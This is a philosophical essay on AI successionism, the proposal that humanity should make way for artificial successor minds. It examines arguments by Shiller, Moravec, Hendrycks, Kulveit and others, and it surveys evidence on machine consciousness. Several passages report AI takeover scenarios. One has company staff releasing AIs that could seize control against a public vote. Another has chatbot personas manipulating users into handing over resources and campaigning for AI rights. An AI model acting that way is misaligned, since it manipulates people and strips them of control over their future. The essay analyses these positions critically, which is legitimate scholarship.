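Knutzen's appeal to progress-value gives a species a reason against extinction only if it has begun worthwhile projects of this kind and not yet completed them all. Knutzen accepts this limit because there may be other reasons to continue. For someone who relies on unfinished projects alone, the argument supports postponing extinction until they are complete.

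Some projects end well. Smallpox eradication had a clear goal, people reached it, and nobody regrets that the work is over. Science may never be completed, because nature may not be fully comprehensible or our minds may not be up to it. Knutzen compares long projects to a relay race in which the early runners share in a victory that they don't live to see. If officials abandon a race on the last lap, nobody wins. But an incomplete science is not a failure, because physicists discovered quantum mechanics whether or not anyone ever finds a unified theory of the forces.

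A slow decline would leave time for much of this work. After a century at 1.4 children per woman, there would still be about 2.1 billion people, roughly as many as when physicists worked out quantum mechanics, though the population would be much older on average. Later generations could choose questions they had a fair chance of answering and skip projects such as giant telescopes. If it matters only that somebody understands nature, human or not, they could also hand the work to machines.

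## Comparing human survival with successor minds

Successor minds are artificial or radically altered minds that would take humanity's place. People who hope for them may want them to have good lives of their own or to carry on our knowledge and ideals. A machine could advance that knowledge, even complete physics, without ever enjoying or minding anything.

### Good lives and inherited ideals

Successor machines might live in deep contentment but have no interest in science or justice, and they might have deleted every human library. Their lives would be well worth living, but almost nothing of ours would continue in them. Another successor might be a network of automated laboratories and courts that extends physics, preserves the text of Homer and settles disputes fairly, although no part of it has subjective experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness.

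If welfare requires experience, a total utilitarian would choose the contented machines and give the network no value for its own sake. Someone who wants only to see science completed would choose the network. Successors could also know all of Homer, share our ideals and suffer constantly. It would be cruel to create them for the sake of having faithful heirs.

The roboticist Hans Moravec was interested mainly in inheritance. In passages from his 1988 book *Mind Children* that organism.earth reproduces, he expects machines to take over their own maintenance, reproduction and improvement. Culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next without human biology, and our DNA would "find itself out of a job". He expects machine awareness to develop into consciousness comparable with ours, but he writes little in these passages about whether the machines would be happy.

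Machines may win an evolutionary race with humans, but that wouldn't make their victory good. A culture can change into something its founders would have hated. Moravec is optimistic because people, unlike evolution, can choose goals and steer towards them. But this helps only if people keep doing so after the machines no longer depend on them.

*The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) describes a gentler transition. Moravec expected robots to reason like humans by about 2040. Taxes on automated industries would fund a pension for every human, as the retirement age fell towards birth. Only humans would ever have the vote. Anyone who wanted to become a machine of unlimited power would have to give up legal standing as a human and leave Earth. They would receive a severance payment to set up home in space.

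Moravec has few qualms about keeping superior minds in bondage, because engineers could build them to enjoy it. Such robots might have very pleasant lives, but they would do little to carry on our beliefs about freedom.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that we should make way for artificial beings because their lives could be better than ours. His argument has five premises:

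1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to spare these minds our defects, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing could satisfy.
3. The land, energy and materials that support human lives could instead support much better artificial lives.
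4. When a modest sacrifice on our part would make the lives of later generations much better, we should make it, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Humanity could die out in relative comfort.

Shiller concludes that, once such beings are possible, we should arrange our own extinction and devote our resources to them. Humanity could fade out, with each generation much smaller than the last. He doesn't want to force anyone or stop people from having children, and he leaves open whether refusing would be wrong. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

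The main moral premise is the one about future generations, which Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He supports it with a principle that few people deny, that we shouldn't benefit ourselves when doing so lowers the welfare of later generations by far more. Suppose we burn a great deal of coal. Different people will then be alive in 2200 than if we had burned less, so nobody in the hotter world can complain that we made her worse off. If burning the coal is still wrong, it seems to be because we chose a future with lower welfare over one with higher welfare. We would be making the same kind of choice if we could have happier artificial successors but went on having human children instead.

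One might reply that we wrong the future only if we make it worse than it would have been in the normal course of events. Shiller answers that there is no obvious normal course when so much depends on what we choose. I find this less convincing for reproduction than for energy policy, since humans having human children is a very clear default. He also argues that almost every large policy will harm some future people and benefit others. If only the harms counted, we could hardly do anything, so the benefits must have some weight too.

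Shiller also appeals to the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select the child they expect to have the best life. If an artificial child is one of the options, it may well be the one with the best expected life. Shiller prefers his own principle because it also covers generations beyond the next, which might live in a lasting utopia.

### Whether the argument needs the total view

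Shiller doesn't explain why we owe future generations anything. He mentions that we might have reason to create as many happy people as possible, or only to make sure that whoever exists is well off. The table compares three futures that use the same resources. It leaves out everyone who has already lived.

| Future | Individuals | Welfare of each | Total | Average | Critical level of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
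| Humans | 10 billion | 6 | 60 billion | 6 | 10 billion |
| Happier machines | 10 billion | 9 | 90 billion | 9 | 40 billion |
| More numerous machines | 100 billion | 5 | 500 billion | 5 | 0 |

All three views rank the happier machines above the humans, so the argument doesn't depend on the total view. But only the total view ranks the more numerous machines above the humans. Shiller points out that machines might need no farmland and much less space than we do. If this allows more of them to exist, it strengthens his case only for someone who thinks more lives are better.

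The argument depends on rejecting the Narrow Telic Principle, the view that an outcome can't be worse if it would be worse for no one. Machines that never exist lose nothing, so on this principle a human future isn't worse than theirs. Shiller responds with the coal example, in which emissions harm only people who wouldn't otherwise have existed. Anyone who uses the principle to reject the argument will also find it hard to object to those emissions.

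### Design, comfort and other objections

Even if engineers could create beings with excellent lives, they might not. Moravec expects household robots to be "styled, outfitted and programmed to please the customers". A company that sells such robots has a reason to make them useful and have them act cheerful, but they could do both without being well off. Shiller's premise is about what we will be able to do, so he also needs an assumption about who will build these beings and why.

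Some people think that struggle and limitation give human lives their depth. Shiller replies that designers could include these, even mortality and failed romances, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount of misery. That seems true, but the designers would have to know the right amount. Philosophers still disagree about whether a good life consists of pleasure, satisfied desires or a longer list of goods, and a mistake about this could affect every mind built to the same plan.

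Another objection is that we could improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller thinks it will probably be easier to start afresh than to repair human bodies, which didn't evolve to be easy to fix. He adds that even perfected humans would need a lot of land and food.

The claim that humanity could end in comfort is harder to assess. Shiller says the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. The progeny could also care for them, but whether they would prevent the despair that Scheffler predicts depends on what they inherit. A physicist could leave her data to machines that want to understand nature. If her successors were the contented machines that delete libraries, her work would be as futile as in Scheffler's infertile world. So the harm to us may be small only if the successors carry on some of our projects, even though Shiller's case for creating them rests on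 their welfare.

Shiller accepts that readers could take his argument as a reason to reject its assumptions. A sceptic could deny that we can make artificial minds or know that we have made them, that anything could replace what is valuable in us, or that we owe much to future generations. Conservatives about value will deny that a replacement makes up for the loss, though Shiller suspects that bias towards our own species explains much of the resistance. In a footnote he says it is about as plausible that we should also replace all animal life on Earth, partly to end the suffering of wild animals. That follows quite naturally from his premises, and I suspect it will make many readers trust them less.

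### Successors as insurance against disaster

Someone can want successors without thinking they would be better than us. The forum post *why i am not a successionist* supports trying to build a worthy AI successor if extinction is nearly inevitable, but rejects choosing one because it would be better than our own descendants.

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose this kind of fallback successor. They think humans collectively have great intrinsic value and that we should try to prevent our extinction. But if the climate or an incurable virus were slowly making the Earth uninhabitable for us, we could build humanoid robots to preserve part of that value.

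Lavazza and Vilaça model their robot successors on Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who studies a sick girl so that she can replace her if the girl dies. Each successor would learn a particular person's voice, posture, knowledge, tastes and affections, and engineers would load it with memories as stories, images and sounds. Since people would never agree on which traits to pass on or whom to copy, Lavazza and Vilaça would leave these choices to a machine-learning algorithm. They suggest that we could decide democratically to rely on it.

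The proposal works only if the threat is slow, because a sudden nuclear war would leave no time to build many robots. A thousand-year fall in the birth rate would be slow enough, but the Earth would still be habitable and people could decide to have more children, so there would be much less need for the robots as insurance.

In the commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler (2024) objects that effort spent on building successors might be better spent on avoiding extinction, including through work on AI safety. A hostile superintelligence could also stop us from building successors. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might be able to resist it, but Erler replies that any friendly AI strong enough to protect the successors should be able to protect humans too. He accepts that making no plans for the worst case may be irresponsible, so his objection is mainly about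 priorities.

Another commentator, the philosopher Walter Glannon, asks whether creating such beings could give rise to value at all. He also doubts that an algorithm could guarantee successors much better than us, since it would have to work from human concepts. But if the successors were entirely different from us, human standards might not apply to them. This is a problem for anyone who expects the heirs to our ideals to be far wiser than we are, though it doesn't rule out modest improvements. A robot that kept its promises more often than we do, for example, would be better by a standard we already accept.

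### What successors without experience would be worth

Lavazza and Vilaça think their robots would probably not be conscious in the way we are. They still see some value in the robots, because the robots could extend knowledge and behave morally, for instance by accepting damage to themselves for another's sake. The robots might also restart sentient life from simple chemicals, or speed up its evolution.

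Unconscious successors would have instrumental value if they might restart sentient life, and the amount would depend on how likely they were to do so. Suppose a new sentient world would be worth 60 and the robots had a 10% chance of producing one. Their existence would then be worth 6, even if the robots had no value in themselves.

It is more doubtful whether they would be valuable in themselves. Erler expects that few of us would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, unaware of anything, even if we gained encyclopaedic knowledge or finished a novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He also doubts that there would be much value in a world where systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, kept advancing science and culture with no conscious observer.

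A perfectionist could dispute this. On Hurka's account, knowledge requires a match between a mind and the world, and it isn't obvious that the mind has to feel anything. But Knutzen defended the value of scientific progress partly on the grounds that science gives meaning to the lives of those who take part, and this defence doesn't apply if the scientists have no conscious experience. Their work would be much like Knutzen's pattern of lights that nobody sees.

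If a person survives wherever her memories, beliefs and desires continue, and if these don't require conscious experience, people could survive as unconscious machines. Erler considers this coherent, but he isn't persuaded by the assumptions behind it. With conscious successors, the same view of survival would allow what he calls a "benign" extinction, in which the species ends but its members live on in another form.

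### The evidence on machine consciousness

Nobody knows whether any existing machine is conscious. Most of the recent evidence concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Derek Shiller, whose argument for replacement assumed that machines could be conscious, is one of the people studying it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) assesses the evidence under several leading theories of consciousness instead of choosing one. It finds that the evidence counts against consciousness in language models from 2024, but not decisively, and much more strongly against consciousness in simpler AI systems.

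Other results from 2026 are mixed. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) reports the negative finding in its title. *Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness* (2026), a conference paper, claims to find weak evidence of subjective experience in Meta's Llama 2 and much stronger evidence in Llama 3.1. Until other researchers reproduce this result with the same method, it is a single claim in a field that, as the paper notes, has hundreds of conflicting theories.

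One difficulty is that the same behaviour supports opposite conclusions. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) compares an optimist and a sceptic about language models. The optimist says that the models stay coherent over time, respond more strongly to more significant events, and behave in line with their self-reports. The sceptic replies that the self-reports don't reliably match behaviour and that coherence breaks down in unfamiliar situations, and accepts only that the models pass conversational tests, which developers in effect trained them to pass. More capable models will probably show more of the signs the optimist cites, but the two will still disagree about whether what matters is behaviour, internal structure or something deeper.

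Conversational tests are especially weak evidence of consciousness in systems that learn from human writing. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner devised one that asks a machine about topics like reincarnation and exchanging bodies, because they thought only a conscious being would handle these ideas easily. Lavazza and Vilaça think advanced language models could easily pass it unless their training prevented it. But human writing often discusses ghosts and reincarnation, so a model could learn the right answers without any conscious experience.

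Proof that a machine was conscious would not show whether its life was good. A conscious successor might be blissful, bored or in constant distress, and a cheerful manner would be weak evidence of happiness if its makers had trained it to be cheerful. *Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness* suggests that its method could also detect emotions in AI systems. If that worked, it would be more useful for judging the replacement of humans than a test for consciousness alone. But successors might have a completely different design from language models, so evidence about today's systems may not apply to them.

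### An expected-value comparison

The expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose human survival is worth 100, and successors would be worth 1,000 if they flourish, −500 if they suffer and 0 if they feel nothing.

If the successors have a 20% chance of flourishing and a 15% chance of suffering, replacement is worth 0.20 × 1,000 − 0.15 × 500 = 125, which is better than human survival at 100. If the chance of flourishing is only 15% and the chance of suffering stays the same, replacement is worth 150 − 75 = 75, which is worse. The two options are equal when the chance of flourishing is 17.5%. Research on machine consciousness is nowhere near precise enough to establish whether the chance of flourishing is 15% or 20%.

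The result also depends on what the outcomes are worth:

- **Unconscious successors.** With a 15% chance of flourishing, there is a 70% chance that the successors feel nothing. For replacement to match human survival, unconscious successors would have to be worth about 36 instead of 0, more than a third as much as humanity.
- **Flourishing successors.** A value of 1,000 is natural on the total view if there would be many more of them than of us. If they were only half as happy again as humans and no more numerous, a figure of 150 might be fairer. Replacement would then be worth −45, even with a 20% chance of flourishing.
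- **Human survival.** If the suffering of farm animals reduced the value of human survival from 100 to 50, replacement would be better even with a 15% chance of flourishing.

The gamble worth 75 is a poor replacement for humanity but might be good insurance against extinction. If humans are going to die out anyway, the alternative is an empty future worth 0. On these figures, conscious successors are better than nobody whenever their chance of flourishing is more than half their chance of suffering.

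We can use the same numbers to assess Erler's point about priorities. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of extinction, and we could prepare successors to use only in that case. Preparing them adds 0.10 × 75 = 7.5 in expected value, so prevention would be better if the same effort could reduce the chance of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points. If the successors would certainly be unconscious and worth only 6, preparing them would add just 0.6, and reducing the risk by even one percentage point would be better.

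### Sharing the world

So far the comparison has assumed that either humans or successors get all the resources. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), consider dividing them between the two. They argue that some digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", which gain far more welfare from the same resources than humans do. Such minds might need very little to live on, think much faster than we do, or have much more intense pleasures.

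Shulman and Bostrom consider a split in which digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. They say a total utilitarian would find this about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. It may also be more than 90% as good for humans as having everything themselves, because an economy run by digital minds could be so rich that even a tiny share would be enormous.

In the example, suppose human survival on this small share is worth 90 instead of 100. If the successors give up 0.01% of the resources, the gamble on them is still worth almost 75, so sharing is worth about 165. With the more favourable odds, it is worth about 215. In both cases, sharing is better than human survival alone or replacement.

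Even with sharing, creating digital minds could be too risky. If digital minds had a 5% chance of flourishing and a 15% chance of suffering, they would be worth −25. Sharing would then be worth 65, and it would be better for humans to carry on alone.

Shiller allows that we might keep a token number of humans in small communities for the sake of diversity. This concession matters more than he suggests, because his argument then supports a much smaller human population rather than extinction. A strict total utilitarian might still favor replacing even these communities. Suppose successors with all the resources would certainly produce a million units of value. Reserving 0.01% of the resources for humans would reduce that by 100 units, and the humans would add back 90, so complete replacement is better by 10 units. That gain is only one part in 100,000, so anyone who thinks humanity's survival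 has even a little value of its own could reasonably decide to keep the humans.

The harder problem may be keeping the arrangement stable and fair. Digital minds could copy themselves quickly, so if each had a vote, humans would soon depend on their goodwill. Moravec avoids this by giving robots no vote, but that is hard to justify if they are conscious and as wise as we hope. Enjoying their position wouldn't make it fair, any more than it would for a human raised to enjoy servitude.

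Replacement could still be the best option if sharing were impossible, perhaps because only machines could survive on a ruined Earth or because any attempt to share would end in war. It could also be best if people no longer wanted to continue. In Vinding's childless world, the robots that look after the last people feel nothing. Suppose those people could make the robots conscious, with the odds that give an expected value of 75. On the total view they should do it, because the alternative is an empty world. Someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry could reasonably tell them not to, because the chance of happiness would be no reason to risk creating suffering.

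## Deciding whether humans may favour their own kind

In the earlier example, a future of flourishing successors was worth 1,000 and a human future 100. Even if everyone knew that successor minds would be conscious and far happier than we are, many people would still refuse to let them replace us. Critics call this refusal a prejudice, while its defenders compare it with loyalty to a family or a people.

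### The charge of speciesism

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer made the word "speciesism" famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). According to *Science and Speciesism*, Singer credited the word to Richard Ryder and defined it as a "prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of one's own species and against the interests of other species. If a pig and a child are in equally bad pain, Singer thinks that caring less about the pig's pain because of its species is like caring less about a person's pain because of their race.

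This is a strong argument against mistreating conscious machines that already exist. If machines in a data centre were suffering, their not being human would be a poor reason to ignore them. But the argument doesn't extend to machines that nobody has built, because unlike Singer's pigs, they have no interests to neglect, so a couple who have a child instead of building a happier machine haven't discriminated against the machine.

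Anyone who accuses people of speciesism for not building the machines has to assume that the happiness of possible beings is a reason to create them. Total utilitarians believe this, but someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry does not, and can agree with everything Singer says about pigs while seeing nothing wrong with leaving the machines unbuilt.

### Williams on loyalty to humanity

The English philosopher Bernard Williams replied to Singer in "The Human Prejudice". Grau (2016) reconstructs and defends the essay in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Williams denies that there is a cosmic point of view from which things matter. Humans don't have to be important to the universe, because it is enough that they "matter more to us". He thinks we can hold this view and still care about animals, and that extending our sympathy to them is itself a human disposition.

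Singer and those who share his view would replace the category "human" with features such as sentience or rationality, an approach Williams calls personism. Williams asks why those features should count. If they count because we care about them, he replies that we care about being human too. If they count because the world is simply better for containing rational beings, he thinks this brings back the cosmic point of view, and that we are imagining our own best qualities "cheered on by the universe".

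Williams then imagines visitors from space who are wiser and better than we are, and who conclude that the universe would be better without our prejudices, or without us. A personist who wanted to resist could never be sure that their wish to do so wasn't another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks humans could resist out of loyalty to their species, as a people might defend its culture against a group that wanted to absorb it. He thinks the remaining question would then be "Which side are you on?" (quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth*, 2011).

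The comparison with cultures also shows why such loyalty is worrying, and Williams mentions the lies and violence that often go with it. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that racists could treat race as a basic reason, just as Williams treats humanity. Grau answers that Williams is describing how people actually think. Racists tend to discriminate without saying why, or they invent reasons, such as claims about intelligence, whereas people openly say "it's a human being" and feel no need to add anything. Even if this is true, racism would be just as wrong if racists stopped inventing reasons for it.

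Savulescu also argues that personists don't need a cosmic point of view, because they can appeal to things humans value and to the badness of suffering. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* similarly argue that someone who denies that humans are more important is also judging from a human point of view, so we still have to ask which group loyalties are acceptable.

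Williams distinguishes speciesism from racism partly because oppressed people eventually speak for themselves, while other animals never will. That difference may not last, since successor minds could speak for themselves. If a conscious machine asked for something it badly needed, and asked why its happiness counted for less, "we are human" would be a feeble reply. Williams seems right that a person can favour humans without believing anything false about the universe, but that doesn't settle how far she may favour them.

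### Families and descendants

In *why i am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery accepts that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She objects to replacement because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She wouldn't have her family killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place.

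Panickssery would accept very gradual improvement in which each generation comes from the last and endorses the process, like the evolution that produced us. She contrasts this with a story about chimps who raise llamas for meat. The llamas eventually become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. However admirable the llamas are, they have replaced the chimps instead of descending from them.

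She says biology gave her this preference. That alone can't justify it, since biology also gave many people an urge to hurt their rivals. But most people who think hard about that urge want to be rid of it, while few who think hard about loving their children want to stop.

The comparison with family is most convincing for the next generation or two. A family tree has about a billion places thirty generations back, or about 900 years ago, so a descendant that far in the future would have only the faintest connection with any one of us. One participant in a debate on LessWrong, an internet forum, feels no more attached to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of machines. Panickssery could reply that nobody has to love such distant people, because the species continues if each generation loves its own children and wants them to have children too. Like Lenman's generation-centred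 reasons, this reply gives a generation that doesn't want children no reason to continue the species.

People can also love those they aren't related to. A defender of succession on LessWrong imagines a woman who knows an AI so compassionate, intelligent and poetic that she would rather leave the world to it than have children. She isn't maximising anything, and her preference seems as natural as Panickssery's. If affection can justify keeping the world for one's descendants, it should also justify leaving one's own share to an adopted heir.

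### Permission and greater worth

A mother who saves her son from a burning house before going back for two other children needn't think he is worth more than they are. She would expect their own mother to save them first. If her son were worth more than the two others together, their mother and the firefighters would also have reason to save him first.

The same distinction applies to species. Someone who claims that the human future is a better outcome than the successors' future has to count human welfare more than ten times as much as machine welfare, or find some other value in humanity that makes up the difference. If the claim is right, visitors from another planet should agree with it. Someone who claims only that humans are permitted to favour their own future can leave the figures at 100 and 1,000, admit that the successors' future would be better, and still choose ours, though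 the visitors would have no reason to share that choice. Cohen's notion of personal valuing, caring about a thing because it is one's own, is enough for such a permission.

Williams may think that humans have a duty of loyalty to their own kind, not just permission to favour it. He suspects that personists would end up as collaborators with the visitors, which suggests that he sees siding with the visitors as a betrayal. Such a duty is harder to defend than a permission. Most people, for example, would think a man generous, or at worst odd, if he left his money to strangers instead of to his prosperous children.

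The defender of succession on LessWrong objects to relying on permissions. If people may pursue what they want without justifying it, AI researchers may want machines to inherit the Earth, and the machines may want it too, so succession would happen anyway. This would follow if the permission had no limits, but it does have limits. A mother may save her own child first, but she may not throw someone else's child out of a lifeboat. Likewise, a researcher may prefer machines to people, but that doesn't entitle him to impose machines on eight billion people who disagree.

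### Eigenism

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has proposed a formula for this kind of partiality. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, suggests that an agent should weight each being's welfare by how closely that being is connected with the agent:

S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

Here w(i) is the welfare of being i, and c(i) is how much of the agent's own pattern (its memories, values, relationships and so on) i carries. Setting c to 1 for the agent and 0 for everyone else gives egoism, while setting it to 1 for every being that can feel gives utilitarianism. Hendrycks thinks the right weights lie in between, so a parent should care more about her own child than about a stranger but still care about the stranger.

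He applies the formula to communities as well as individuals. A simple version treats a community's pattern as a collection of separate pieces, such as a language or a shared memory, and divides the credit for each piece equally among its n carriers, so each gets 1/n. Adding up the carriers' weighted welfare gives the weight of the piece times their average welfare, so extra carriers add nothing unless they raise that average.

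Take the three futures from the comparison of humans and machines:

- **Humans at welfare 6.** If they carry the whole pattern, they score 6, whether there are ten billion of them or one billion.
- **Happier machines at welfare 9.** They score 9 times the share of the pattern they carry, so they beat the humans only if they carry more than two thirds of it.
- **More numerous machines at welfare 5.** They score at most 5, however many there are.

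Hendrycks concludes that Eigenism rules out replacing humanity, because he expects generic machines to share almost none of our history. But this simple version rules out only replacement by machines that share little of it. Machines that had our memories, languages and projects and lived at welfare 9 would score 9 to our 6. The formula also has some of the faults of the average view. If ten people know a song, nine of them at welfare 6 and one at 3, the song contributes more when the person at 3 forgets it, because the average rises from 5.7 to 6.

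A commenter in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, worries that Eigenism might license sexism and racism, because people feel closer to others of the same sex or race. Hendrycks denies that it supports racism. But the commenter points out that the estimates in Hendrycks's paper give a family dog about 75% as much weight as all strangers from different cultures combined.

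The worry is greater when governments use the formula. Hendrycks plausibly says that the Mayor of Chicago would betray the city by selling its parks to buy a supercomputer that would feel bliss thousands of times more intense than ours. But newly arrived immigrants also share little of a city's history, and a mayor who gave their welfare less weight for that reason would treat them unjustly.

### If another species had to make room for us

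We can test partiality towards our own kind by imagining that humans are the successors. Suppose a billion intelligent creatures live on another planet, each at welfare level 4. Ten billion new humans could live there at level 6, but only if the natives stopped reproducing. Total welfare would rise from 4 billion to 60 billion. The natives refuse because they want their own kind to continue. Few of us would call them bigots or think they owed us the planet. If their reason justifies refusing, the same reason should justify humans in refusing to be replaced.

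Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) describes a more violent case, in which an advanced alien fleet is coming to kill us and take Earth's resources. Alexander bets that even Larry Page, the Google co-founder who reportedly favours digital life, would support the humans. He also asks whether it was racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. But these cases involve killing, and Alexander thinks rights to life, liberty and property explain our reaction. He would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't use force. The peaceful case is a better test of loyalty because nobody dies early, and the natives still seem entitled to refuse.

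The case is different if the ten billion people already exist, in ships that are running out of air, and the natives have several empty continents. If the natives turned the ships away because they preferred their own kind, most of us would be appalled. So reversing the roles supports a species that declines to create its replacements, but not one that refuses to share with minds that already exist and need help. If companies built billions of conscious machines before anyone had decided whether to welcome them, humans could be in the natives' position.

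We can consistently defend the natives even though we might not exist if some earlier species had managed to keep the world for itself. A child of her father's second marriage can likewise be glad to exist without thinking that he should have left his first wife.

### Refusal and consent

People who refuse to be replaced may have a claim that doesn't depend on how good their reasons are. A patient can refuse an operation that would clearly help her, and a surgeon who operates anyway wrongs her even if she recovers. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* makes a similar argument about humanity. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to replace them are force and trickery, neither of which would make the replacement right.

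A successionist could answer that governments sometimes override refusals for the sake of a better outcome, as when they make a farmer sell a field for a railway. But the farmer can use the payment to buy another field. A government that sterilised people to make room for happier machines could give them money and comfort, but not the descendants they wanted.

Majority support wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose 99% of eight billion people were happy to make way. They could decide to have no children, but the other 80 million could carry on, as the survivors could in Parfit's example of a war that kills 99% of people. Giving up their own share of the future wouldn't entitle the majority to give away the land and energy that the minority need.

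Unanimous acceptance would be different, but it would be hard to obtain because hundreds of millions of people are young children who could not validly agree to the end of their species. If births stopped, everyone would be an adult after 18 years, and the youngest could still have children if they objected. A unanimous decision then would count for much more than one that adults made on the children's behalf.

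People would also have to agree freely. Kulveit notes that some chatbot personas have already persuaded people to give them resources, become emotionally dependent on them and campaign for AI rights. More capable systems will be better at this. If humanity agreed to make way after years of conversation with the machines that stood to benefit, its consent would be suspect even if nobody had lied.

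Kulveit adds that people now alive have no right to make such a decision for all the humans who might exist later. But the appeal to future humans doesn't show that the living would exceed their rights. If possible people have no claim to exist, none of them has grounds for complaint. If they do have a claim, possible successors presumably have one too, and there might be more of them than future humans.

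So informed and unanimous acceptance would probably mean that replacement wronged none of the people who agreed to it, but it wouldn't show that replacement was a good idea. The successors might suffer, and on Frick's view something of great value would still be lost. Similarly, a family that freely agrees to burn a Vermeer it owns violates no one's property rights but still destroys a valuable painting.

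### The public dispute over successionism

Successionism, the view that humanity should welcome or work towards handing the future to successor minds, was publicly controversial by late 2026. It began to attract attention with a 2015 argument between Larry Page and Elon Musk. In the Business Insider report that Alexander quotes, Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) adds that Page reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness as "sentimental nonsense". These accounts are second-hand, but on a fair reading, Page thinks that digital minds are the next step in evolution and that holding them back merely because they aren't human would be prejudice.

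Musk's position now looks less clear. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces a post from 5 October 2026 in which Musk calls spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. The AI critic Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. That is a natural reading of the metaphor, but Musk doesn't say in the post that humans should die out.

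Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, is much more explicit. In September 2025 he held a symposium in New York on creating a "Worthy Successor", which Sigal Samuel reported in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella thinks consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is one torch that carries its flame. If AI could carry the flame much further, and experience kinds of bliss and value we can't imagine, he thinks we should consider letting it. His argument requires only the belief that what is best about us could exist in a better form elsewhere, which someone can hold without contempt for humans.

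Samuel found several views at the symposium. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing. A biologist wanted humans to merge with AI, and a researcher from a large AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. Samuel replies, much as Williams does, that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. But the successors Faggella imagines would be conscious, so their lives could be valuable to them. The reply works better against someone who values intelligence whether or not it is conscious.

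Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, thinks the greater danger comes from people who may not want extinction at all. He distinguishes accelerationists, who believe that more intelligent beings are our rightful heirs, from utilitarians, who want as much welfare as possible. He counts the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who has said that "we should not resist succession", among the accelerationists. When someone asked Sutton about human extinction, he said it would be OK if we really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. One can agree with that and still doubt that anyone could know we were holding the universe back.

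The researcher Andrew Critch's personal estimate is that about 5% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10% because it will be morally superior. Hendrycks worries that utilitarians might risk extinction for the chance of an enormous future. For example, if the public voted to keep humans in control, utilitarians at an AI company might release AIs that could take over. He concedes that perhaps none of the influential people he names would endorse extinction. He cites the utilitarian Matthew Adelstein, who argues for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", but humans could hand over control without dying out.

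In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one reply points out that utilitarians can favour human survival because AIs may feel nothing, suffer or build a poor future. It also objects that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its implications, as slave owners might have done. That objection is fair, but it doesn't answer his separate argument that, even if impartial utilitarianism is true, a few employees have no right to gamble with everyone else's future.

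Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the word "successionism" draws attention to people who want wholly new machines to displace us, and away from the many who want posthuman descendants, such as uploaded minds. Torres regards both groups as pro-extinctionist, since our biological species would probably disappear either way. Many in the second group would say that they want humanity to grow rather than end.

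Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is one of Torres's examples. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes a 2017 post in which Altman wrote that we could either start digital intelligence and then "fade into an evolutionary tree branch", or work out how to merge with it successfully. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". The two statements are consistent if a merged human is still human, but Torres denies that a merged human would be.

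Torres also cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that uploads carry risks but might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres accepts that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out, but infers that it would die out, because posthumans would have no use for us and would want our resources. That is a prediction about what posthumans would do, and someone can naively hope for coexistence without secretly wanting extinction.

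By November the argument had widened to include people who expect humans to survive but lose control. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company who saw rule by a benevolent AI as our only likely future once superintelligence arrives. He would have preferred a different outcome, but thought this one much better than everyone dying. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in a post that we shouldn't be okay with a "handover" of society to AI (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). Humans would still exist after losing control, but they may no longer be able to refuse if something else proposes to end their species.

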